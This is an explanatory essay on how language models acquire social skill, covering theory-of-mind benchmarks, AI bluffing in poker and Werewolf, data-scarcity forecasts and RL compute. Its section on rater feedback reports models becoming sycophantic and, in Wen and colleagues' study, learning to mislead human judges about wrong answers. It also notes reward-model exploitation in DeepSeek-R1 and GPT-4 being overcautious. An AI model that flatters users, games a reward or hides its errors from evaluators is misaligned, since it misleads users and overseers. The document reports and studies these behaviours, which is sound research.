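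Anchoring a system to human play can also keep it from finding new strategies. A strong anchor would have discouraged the new corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero found, and there may be negotiating tactics that it would discourage too. Cicero used a strong anchor to predict people and a weak one to choose its own moves. A language model that uses the same weights to interpret its counterpart's messages and write the replies has no obvious way to set the two anchors separately.

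These games also leave the effect of competition on language mostly untested. Cicero learned to write entirely by imitation, with no rewards for its messages. Its designers also conditioned its messages on the moves it intended to make, which made it largely honest in a game where lying is common. Lewis and colleagues' much smaller bots did earn rewards for their sentences, and they learned to bluff.

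## 2020 to 2026: social skill learned from text and human feedback

Cicero learned to write diplomatic messages by predicting what people had written in similar positions. This kind of prediction can teach social skills. Suppose the bicycle buyer writes that a shop across town has the same bike for $150. The seller's reply depends on whether the seller believes this and how badly the seller wants a sale this week. A network that can estimate both from the earlier messages will assign a higher probability to the seller's actual reply, so its loss will be lower.

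A simple story shows how tracking who saw what can lower a network's prediction loss. John puts a book in a box and leaves. While he is away, Mary moves it to a basket. John comes back, and the text continues "John looks for the book in the". A network that doesn't track who saw what might give "box" and "basket" a probability of 50% each, for a loss of 0.69 at that token. If it registers that John was away and gives "box" 95%, the loss is 0.05. *Making sense of transformer success* argues more generally that interpreting sentences with verbs like "think" and "believe" takes some theory of mind, so a network that writes new sentences of this kind needs it too.

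The argument proves less than it seems to, because a network can predict the next word equally well if it has learned only that people in stories like this look for an object where they left it. Pretraining reinforces whatever predicts the word, so it favors real belief tracking only where such shortcuts fail. Most of the dispute over theory of mind in language models has been about whether a given model has learned to track beliefs or has learned only the shortcuts.

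### False beliefs and transparent bags

John's story is a false-belief task, which psychologists use with young children. Michal Kosinski at Stanford gave such tasks to 11 language models. To rule out memorised answers, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75% of them, which *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) puts at the level of six-year-olds. The result meant that either theory of mind had emerged in these models without anyone intending it, or the standard tests do not measure it.

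Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded to an early version of Kosinski's study by taking the stories that GPT-3.5 had passed and changing details that ought to change the answer. In one of the original stories, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to complete "She believes that the bag is full of".

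| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | chocolate |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | popcorn |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | not chocolate |
| A friend she trusts has told her it holds popcorn | 97% | popcorn |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | popcorn |

The same thing happened with a story in which Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself. Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. A program that gets 100 small multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorised a table, so its high score is not good evidence that it can multiply.

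That is a good argument against GPT-3.5 having a general ability, but it is less clear that what the model lacked was theory of mind. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container stories a little at a time and found that models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. This is a gap in common sense about seeing. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. The GPT models also did poorly, but when so many people fail a test, failing it hardly proves a lack of theory of mind.

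Strachan and colleagues also ran a much broader comparison, with 1,907 human participants in total. They tested hints, irony, misdirection and faux pas as well as false beliefs, and wrote new items for each published test in case the models had seen the originals. People and models all scored near the maximum on false beliefs. GPT-4 beat people on irony, hints and "strange stories" about misleading or indirect speech, and did worse than them only on faux pas.

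In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that the character knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. So it could make the inference but didn't commit to it, and Strachan and colleagues suspect that measures to restrain its output had made it overcautious. Meta's LLaMA2-70B outscored people on the original faux pas questions, but apparently because it tended to assume that characters didn't know things.

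### A test with base models

GPT-4 and the chat version of LLaMA2-70B had both gone through feedback training, so their scores can't show what models learn from text alone. Trott, Taylor and colleagues came closer to showing this in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026). They tested 41 open models, many of them base models, on 192 short passages like the one about John's book. For each passage, they compared the probabilities the model gave to "box" and "basket", which doesn't require a question, instructions or chat.

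In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted reliably in the right direction depending on whether the character had seen the object move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The best models, including the base model OLMo 2 13B, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but did not differ significantly with instruction tuning or the amount of training text. If that trend continued, a model ten times the size of OLMo 2 13B would roughly match people, but the main sample stopped at 32 billion parameters and left out the strongest commercial models.

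Trott and colleagues also found that people lean towards the wrong location more after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", presumably because speakers often say "thinks" of somebody who is mistaken. The models had the same bias, and the human effect fell almost exactly in the middle of theirs, so models seem able to learn this pattern of verb use fully from text. Working out who saw what requires keeping track of a scene, and on that every model in the sample had a weaker effect than people. The models had also read far more text than any person ever will, so text looks like an inefficient way to learn this skill.

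### Using a belief

Knowing what a buyer believes is of little use to a seller unless it changes what the seller does next. If a bicycle frame has a crack hidden under the paint, a model can be asked whether the buyer knows about the crack, and also whether the buyer will pay or complain. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three small open models on SimpleToM, a benchmark that pairs questions in this way. Llama-3.1-8B identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour only 28.9% of the time, much worse than guessing between the two options. The model was presumably predicting that people would act on facts they had no way of knowing.

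Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score from 28.9% to 63.2%, and a small amount of extra training on a related question brought it to 69.7%. The model therefore had much of what it needed, but ordinary prompting did not bring it out. Adding a solved example to the prompt improved Llama's predictions of behaviour to 66.0%, but its score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. The gap between explicit and applied questions also isn't universal. On a benchmark about mental states that change over time, Qwen-2.5-7B did better on the applied questions.

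Larger models have had similar trouble with real conversations. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on human dialogues from counselling, emotional support and persuasion. Most could pick a speaker's mental state out of four options at least 80% of the time. The models were then given only a description of the speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, without the dialogue, and asked which of four continuations came next. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro got about 83%, and showing its reasoning to weaker models raised their scores by as much as 76 points.

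These scores probably exaggerate the weakness. Nobody forecasts a conversation without having heard any of it, and the models did better as Yadav and colleagues restored the dialogue. They see this improvement as a reason to withhold the dialogue, since a model can use it to match topics instead of reasoning about minds. Most of the models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro reasoned first. An expert got every item right, but on a sample of only 20.

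The same gap appears when models have to act. Several models in *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark with simulated embodied agents, answered questions about beliefs much better than they completed tasks that depended on those beliefs. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), 16 models that handle both images and text had to coordinate through nonverbal signals. Most did not produce coherent signals, and their partners failed to act on the signals that did appear. The paper leaves open whether RL on the outcome of each trial would help.

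*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested people and language models against opponents that respond. In its inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk on each of 150 rounds, while a programmed employer anticipates the employee's expectations and chooses whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 shirked on about 95% of rounds and earned an average of 0.371 points, compared with 0.545 for people. Its average rose to 0.556 when it had to predict the employer's choice before replying. GPT-5 averaged 0.533 without this step, which was not significantly different from the human average.

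GPT-5 did better still at rock-paper-scissors, which the researchers disguised by renaming the moves with arbitrary letters. The opponents were programs that reasoned to depths of zero, one or two. GPT-5 earned more than people did against all three, and its scores rose as the opponents reasoned more deeply, while people's fell slightly. People were seriously handicapped, however, by having only three seconds for each choice. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to reason at length before it answers, so training on text alone can't account for its results. Still, GPT-4.1's jump suggests that much of the difficulty was in consulting a prediction at all.

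### Playing against each other without practice

None of these models had trained on the game they were playing. Two studies from 2026 go further by making released assistants compete with one another in games full of bluffing. Neither study updates any weights, so any skill the models show comes from earlier training or from notes they make as they play.

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play 100 hands of Texas Hold'em poker per session. The players could keep a file of notes between hands in half of the 20 sessions, and they received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without. The researchers had Claude rate the notes for theory of mind on a scale from level 0, where the notes contain nothing specific about an opponent, to level 5, where the player describes how the opponent sees the player.

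Players with memory used labels such as "aggressive player" in the first few hands and made conditional predictions by about the tenth, and some reached level 5. One wrote "Doyle folds to aggression on the turn", then raised in three consecutive betting rounds with a poor hand until Doyle folded. Bluffs justified by a model of the opponent occurred in 18.2% of hands with memory and advice and in 11.6% with memory alone. Players without memory never got above level 0 and made no such bluffs. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this kind of behaviour.

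The contrast is much less informative than it looks, because the ratings were based on the players' notes and the players without memory were told not to write any files. They would have scored zero however carefully they thought about their opponents. They would also have scored zero on bluffs that counted only if a recorded model of the opponent explained them. Plain bluffs occurred in every condition, in 14% to 25% of hands. GPT-4o largely agreed with Claude's ratings, but that doesn't change the fact that one group had no notes to rate.

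The actual play is better evidence. Players with both memory and advice followed a cautious chart of opening moves in 67% of their decisions, compared with 79% for players with advice but no memory, so the notes probably changed how they played. It is doubtful whether they played better. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55.4% were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the table, which is not significantly better than chance. Stronger descriptions did tend to go with opponents who were unusual. But everyone at a table had the same setup, and one player's winnings are another's losses, so the experiment couldn't show whether the notes helped players win money.

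*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) tests whether a model can bluff and detect bluffs when a player may want to look suspicious. In the party game Werewolf, the werewolves secretly kill a player each night, and by day everybody debates whom to vote out. In the standard game, villagers can do well by voting for whoever looks most suspicious. The paper adds a Jester, who wins only by being voted out, in which case villagers and werewolves both lose. A werewolf should therefore be wary of voting for a suspicious player who is not its partner. The prompts warned every other role about this risk.

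Mittal ran 60 ten-player games of Werewolf with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, each model playing all the roles in its own games. The Jester won 55% of the games, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. GPT-4.1's werewolves voted the Jester out on the first day in 60% to 70% of games, so the Jester won. In a control without a Jester, GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games, so the model evidently had no general difficulty with the rules or the debate. When the Jester was included and the roles were shuffled as in the control, the villagers won 35%.

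Mittal treats the Jester's win rate as a measure of failed theory of mind. This seems too harsh on the villagers. Another model that read the finished transcripts identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, no better than guessing among four roles, so the debates may have contained nothing for a villager to detect. There were also no human players for comparison. The measure is fairer to the werewolves, because they know who their partner is and can rule that player out.

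Models also wrote lessons after playing the Jester. When Mittal fed these back into later games, DeepSeek's Jester went from 3 wins in ten to 7, and Llama's from 4 to 6, though with ten games per condition these gains could easily be luck. DeepSeek's notes included the advice to look like a werewolf without appearing to side with the villagers, a fairly subtle strategy for a model with no practice at the role. Models evidently learn plenty about deception from text, but GPT-4.1's werewolves did not reliably use it when the incentives differed from those of the familiar game.

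### What raters reward

Models also learn social skill from human feedback. The raters who favour courteous answers also like to hear that they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that five commercial assistants often gave up correct answers when a user questioned them. In data used to train reward models, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people had preferred.

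Models can also acquire this habit without feedback. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large models repeated users' political opinions back to them about as much before RL as after it. People flatter one another in writing, so a model that imitates them well will sometimes flatter too. This evidence suggests that feedback failed to remove an existing tendency, and Sharma and colleagues' data show why feedback might strengthen it.

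In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it praising plainly bad ideas. The company started to withdraw the update within days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal holding sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in trials with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

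Trials with users would miss the problem because people tend to like sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss conflicts in their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would be rewarding sycophancy.

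Training on human approval can also reward a model for hiding its mistakes. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with RLHF to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge each result within a few minutes. The models became better at convincing the judges without becoming better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18.3 points for the programs.

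This is a kind of social skill, since the models had become better at influencing the people who judged them, but it doesn't have to involve much insight into those people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) distinguishes causal from associative theory of mind. RLHF can reward a model for features associated with approval, such as a confident tone or a well-chosen quotation, whether or not the model represents why people approve of them.

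In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead of approval. The models then got more answers right, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the models had not been rewarded for good explanations, so their explanations were generally unconvincing and judges tended to choose "unsure". Rewarding correctness therefore doesn't teach a model to explain itself, and the alternative of rewarding approval can teach it to explain away its errors. Wen and colleagues could measure correctness separately from approval because each task had an answer key. Advice about a quarrel with a friend has no answer key, so training can rely only on the rater's judgement.

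Imitation also gives a model no way to test its own messages on someone who can respond. During pretraining, the buyer's next message is already in the transcript, whatever the model would have written as the seller. A model that would have bluffed where the human seller told the truth never finds out whether the buyer would have believed the bluff, and the buyer can't learn to see through the model. The poker-playing models did face opponents who could respond, but their weights stayed fixed, and they recorded what they learned about Doyle in a text file.

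## 2022 to 2026: forecasts that human text would run out

Models learn by imitation from text that people have written, and the amount of that text is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast when training sets would reach the size of the supply. The researchers, from Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, revised the forecast in 2024. They now expected training sets to match the usable stock of public text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year. Jaime Sevilla, one of the researchers, said in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that the group had become a bit more optimistic because broader kinds of data now looked useful.

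### The calculation

Villalobos and colleagues estimate the number of tokens on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, as

$$S(y) = N \times B \times T \times (1+g)^{\,y-2024}$$

$N$ is the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion. $B$ is the plain text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes, and $T$ is a quarter of a token per byte. The growth rate $g$ is between 0% and 10% a year. Multiplying the middle values of $N$, $B$ and $T$ gives about 440 trillion tokens. The researchers report 510 trillion, probably because they simulate the whole range of each input and some of the ranges are lopsided. Their 95% interval is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

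Much of this text is junk, and filtering experiments suggest that developers can use 10% to 40% of it without making the model much worse. But a model can read the same text several times, which multiplies the stock by three to five in the forecast. With 20% usable and a multiplier of four, 510 trillion becomes about 400 trillion. Epoch AI's summary of *Will we run out of data?* gives 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

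On the demand side, training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate they reach 400 trillion in 4.2 years, which gives 2028. Villalobos and colleagues also project demand from computing power. Training takes about 6 FLOP (arithmetic operations) per parameter per token, and the most efficient use of a given amount of compute $C$ is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. So $C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D$ for a dataset of $D$ tokens, or

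$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}$$

Training efficiently on 400 trillion tokens would take about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. The final forecast gives the two projections equal weight. It assumes efficient training, but many developers train smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to run. Using five times as many tokens per parameter requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same compute, which brings forward the date when human text would run out by about a year.

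The largest training set that any developer had disclosed by autumn 2026 appears to be the 48 trillion tokens used to train MiMo-V2.5, which the Chinese company Xiaomi released in April 2026. The forecast's trend would have given about 58 trillion. *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* (Tramel, 2026) lists the earlier sizes needed to estimate more recent growth, including 15.6 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and 40 trillion for its Llama 4 Scout in April 2025.

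| Starting point | Growth per year | Reaches 400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion in 2024 (the forecast) | 2.4× | 2028 |
| 48 trillion in April 2026 | 2.4× | late 2028 |
| 48 trillion, at the rate since Llama 3.1 | 1.9× | 2029 |
| 48 trillion, at the rate since Llama 4 Scout | 1.2× | late 2037 |

The forecast still looks reasonable if growth continues at roughly its longer-run pace. The last row rests on just two models, but it shows how sensitive the date is to a slowdown. Developers also don't always use more text for bigger models. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* has over three times as many parameters as its sibling model but was trained on only 27 trillion tokens.

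A bigger weakness is that 48 trillion is not a count of human text. MiMo-V2.5 also learned from images and sound, and developers' totals can include repeated and machine-written material. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 open-weight releases and found that 37 adequately disclosed the size of the training data, but only three disclosed which domains it came from. The companies with the strongest closed models often don't publish even a size, so outsiders can't tell how close those companies are to the limit.

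### Reading the same text again

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested training language models on repeated text in 2023. According to Villalobos and colleagues' summary, repetition could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text, by training on the remaining quarter four times. Further passes helped less and less. Under the fitted formula, the most that repetition could ever add was between three and fifteen times the original dataset. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to five in their forecast because nobody trains for enough passes to reach fifteen.

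That formula left out overfitting. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that with standard training recipes, too many passes over the same text make a model fit that text ever more closely while its predictions on new text get worse. Stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights, largely fixes this. Ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions, helps further, as does training a new model partly on text that an earlier one generated.

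*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) shows that, for a dataset of 100 million tokens, the older formulas predict that the lowest achievable loss sometimes rises as compute increases. With better settings and an ensemble, however, loss keeps falling. The forecast's multiplier of three to five could therefore be too high for ordinary training recipes and too low for the best ones.

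It is hard to know how much of this carries over to large models, because frontier training sets are more than 300,000 times the size of a 100-million-token one. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that the recipe that is best with unlimited compute can require so many sequential updates that the training run would miss any reasonable deadline. The paper projects its results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, but presents this as an illustration, not a validated estimate.

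A developer short of text could also build a larger model, because larger models learn more from each token. The usual formula for the part of the loss that training can remove shows how far this goes:

$$L = A N^{-a} + B D^{-b}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. Making $N$ infinite removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged. In an efficiently trained model the two terms are similar in size, so an infinitely large model would need only about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss. Villalobos and colleagues reach a matching result for a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens. They find that training larger models on that stock could give the same improvement as efficiently using up to 100 times more compute, which would normally require ten times more data. However, it would actually take 100 to 1,000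 times more compute. They estimate that this would allow three to six more years of progress, at a slowing rate.

### Rewritten text, private text and video

Language models can write text far faster than people can. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36.5 trillion a year. But models trained repeatedly on model output may drift towards bland, unrealistic text, because each generation loses some of the variety of the original human text. Villalobos and colleagues called the evidence on synthetic data mixed, but noted that including human text in the training data reduces the damage.

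Developers have since used a great deal of synthetic text. Meta reported no text from other language models in the pretraining of Llama 3.1, according to Tramel's table, but Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, got 40% of its training mixture from synthetic text and another 15% from rewritten web pages. The American company Arcee had over 8 trillion synthetic tokens made for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 17 trillion tokens. By August 2026, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) had listed synthetic data alongside books and code as an ordinary ingredient of a large corpus.

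A lot of this "synthetic" text has a human source. For Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia had another model rephrase web pages using five prompts, which produced 2.1 trillion tokens. The French company Pleias trained two very small models entirely on synthetic text, but generated that text from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Training on rewrites is like repeating the original text with more variety. Rewriting preserves facts well but may be worse for social learning, because a model that tidies up a forum quarrel could easily remove the sarcasm, the evasions and the point at which somebody stopped replying.

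Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and instant-messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens of private text, and that using all of it would delay the point when human text runs out by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could use this text, because doing so would gravely violate people's privacy and the data belongs to many rival companies. Developers have found it easier to buy access to public writing. Fortune (2024) describes deals with Reddit and news publishers, and says the same need for text is pushing companies towards emails and text messages.

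Images and video add less to the supply of training data than their file sizes suggest. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of images at 300 trillion tokens and video at 1,350 trillion, counting an image or a second of video as worth about 30 tokens of text. Those are rough guesses, and the conversion is a poor measure of what a model can learn from video. Video may be more useful for social skills than for most subjects, because it records the tone and facial expressions that a transcript leaves out. According to Tramel's table, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, on top of the 15.5 trillion tokens used to train its predecessor.

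### "We have but one internet"

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He said that compute was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet". *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* (Dastin, 2024) reports that he suggested two ways forward, using AI to generate new data and having models evaluate several answers before replying.

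If this was a prediction that pretraining would stop growing, it was wrong, at least over the next two years. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for its largest successor. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2. Moonshot also claims that better architecture, data and training recipes made each unit of compute about 2.5 times as productive as before, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. OpenAI also reported pretraining gains in 2026.

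But the qualifier "as we know it" matters. Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that he took Sutskever to mean the end of fast, easy scaling on internet text, which developers had "mostly used up". On that reading, Sutskever's forecast looks much more accurate. Growth since then has relied on rewriting, images and more careful recipes, all of which take more effort than downloading more of the web.

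Even so, Epoch's numbers seem inconsistent with the claim that human text is "mostly used up". If 20% of 510 trillion tokens is usable, about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, decent text exist, and Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion. Either developers have much stricter quality standards than the forecast assumes, or they still had usable text left to train on.

### Data that a model makes for itself

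Scarce text gives developers a reason to use extra compute for outcome-based RL. A model learns less from rereading a web page than it did the first time, but another attempt at a hard problem can produce a solution that nobody has written down, which an automatic check can select for training. Developers also found that RL worked, and training sets were still growing when the shift to RL began, so scarcity can't fully explain it.

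Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay of June 2026, describes RL as a kind of synthetic data generation, with compute spent against a checker to find the good data. He then argues that it still consumes human work on an enormous scale. A model can only learn from a success if it sometimes succeeds. If each attempt has probability $p$ of passing, then the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes is

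$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has a 0.6% chance of producing anything to learn from in 64 attempts, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*. If training on examples by human experts raises its success rate to one in 100, the chance becomes 47%. Patel concludes that developers need examples from experts in every field they care about. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar process. For each domain, such as mathematics or coding, DeepSeek trained a separate copy of the model on high-quality examples and then applied RL. It then trained a single model to match all the specialized copies.

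Patel's evidence is mostly commercial. He points to job listings at Mercor and Surge, companies that supply training data, for people to convert old documents into polished Word files or write realistic merger paperwork. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and the industry earns billions of dollars a year. This is good evidence that developers think they need the data, but weaker evidence of how much worse their models would be without it. Data-free self-play is an attempt to find out how well models can do without such data.

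He also notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He says this is because rivals can collect data from a model's public interface more easily than they can learn training tricks kept inside the company. That is plausible, though these tricks also spread when researchers publish their methods or change jobs.

But much of this expert work doesn't give models human behavior to imitate. Patel's experts write rubrics as well as worked examples, and a rubric defines success but not how a person would achieve it. RL can therefore make models less like people without reducing developers' dependence on people.

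### Conversations without results

The number of tokens probably isn't what limits AI systems' social skill. Meta's messaging apps were carrying 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Villalobos and colleagues put that at 165 trillion tokens a year, but the figure should be nearer 260 trillion, because they converted words to tokens the wrong way round. Nearly all of these messages are private. The public web has plenty of arguments and advice, but it over-represents conversations that people were willing to have in front of strangers. It has few in which a couple decides whether to separate or a manager talks an employee out of quitting.

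Few conversations come with a record of who got what they wanted. A chat about a used bicycle may end with "ok, see you at 6", which doesn't show the most the buyer would have paid or whether anyone turned up. He et al. got that information by assigning target prices to the people they paid to haggle. Cicero's designers had an unusually rich source, 12.9 million messages from games with recorded moves and winners, but Meta's apps carried that many messages about every 11 seconds.

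AI companies have a huge collection of conversations in their own users' chats, with some record of how they turned out. Villalobos and colleagues mention training on users' messages as a possible source of new data. But the record is usually whether the user seemed pleased, and OpenAI reported in 2025 that training on thumbs-up ratings may have helped make a model sycophantic.

Hiring experts only partly fills the gap. An experienced salesperson can write a rubric that rewards patience and penalises bluster, but can't check from a transcript whether a different reply would have closed the deal. Testing that requires a person or a model to play the buyer. If people do it, a group of 64 attempts requires 64 separate negotiations. Using a model costs far less, but He and colleagues' bot became stubborn by practising against one.

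## 2024 to 2026: the growing share of compute spent on reinforcement learning

Developers put much of their early outcome-based RL into maths and code because maths needs no practice partner and a program can check dozens of answers to a problem in moments. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by RL to reason at length before answering. A chart in the announcement showed that o1's score in a mathematics competition kept rising as OpenAI used more compute for RL, but the compute axis had no numbers. Four months later DeepSeek published a much fuller account of similar training.

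### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) covers two models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the cleaner experiment because DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model, skipping the usual first stage of imitating worked examples. DeepSeek had trained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

Each training step began with 32 questions in maths, coding or logic. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers. The model made 16 attempts at every question, each of up to 32,768 tokens. A program then compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code on test cases. It gave equally weighted rewards for a correct result and for keeping to the template. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning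 made sense. GRPO then updated the model from these rewards. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

Before this training, the model scored 15.6% on AIME 2024, a hard competition for American school students. Afterwards it scored 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers, which is well above the average for human competitors. Its responses also grew much longer. The model began to recheck its work, and it suddenly started using the word "wait" more often. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200, scores and response lengths both jumped.

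R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, but R1-Zero started from a model already trained on a great deal of maths and code. DeepSeek thinks this is why it could produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to reason much better without imitating worked solutions during RL, but it provides no evidence that this would work without imitation beforehand.

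R1-Zero was trained with a weak KL penalty (β was 0.001) that anchored it to a frozen reference model. DeepSeek replaced that reference every 400 steps with the latest version of the model in training, whereas Cicero's anchor to human play stayed fixed. A moving anchor slows a model's drift but doesn't limit how far it can go, and R1-Zero did drift. Its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. Unlike Lewis and colleagues' negotiators, it had no partner to develop a private code with. When DeepSeek later added a reward for staying in one language, the model's reasoning became easier to read, but it did slightly worse at its tasks.

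DeepSeek trained its second model, R1, from the same base in several stages, so we can compare how each stage affected scores in maths and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model judges which of two replies to a user is better.

| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: RL on the base model | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1: a few thousand conversational examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
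| R1: then RL on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1: then about 800,000 further examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1: then RL on reasoning and preferences | 79.8% | 87.6% |

RL on reasoning added 15 points in maths and fewer than 6 on AlpacaEval. The last stage added less than 2 points in maths and more than 25 on AlpacaEval, even though it used rewards for preferred answers only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps. The reward evidently affects what a model learns from RL much more than the number of steps does. However, the AlpacaEval gain may overstate R1's improvement. The preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, not people, and DeepSeek collected them with the prompt format of Arena-Hard, which, like AlpacaEval, uses a model as judge. R1 may partly have learned to give answers that such judges rate highly.

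DeepSeek kept the preference stage short because it found that more steps could lead the model to exploit the reward model. The answer checker had remained usable for 10,400 steps. Developers can therefore use far more compute when training against a reliable checker than against an imperfect model of what people like, which puts social skill at a disadvantage as they scale up RL.

### How much RL equals a pretraining run

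Of pretraining's 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 are for running the network forwards and 4 are for working out how to change it. RL takes more, because the model has to write each token before it can train on it. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a rollout token and 6 to train on it, or 8 altogether, and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same figure. With $N$ active parameters, $D$ pretraining tokens and $T$ rollout tokens, the two kinds of training cost the same when

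$$8NT = 6ND, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \tfrac{3}{4}D$$

Pretraining compute for DeepSeek-V3-Base comes to $6 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12})$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. RL on the same model reaches that amount after 11.1 trillion rollout tokens. The number of parameters cancels out, so the token count would be the same for a larger model pretrained on the same amount of text.

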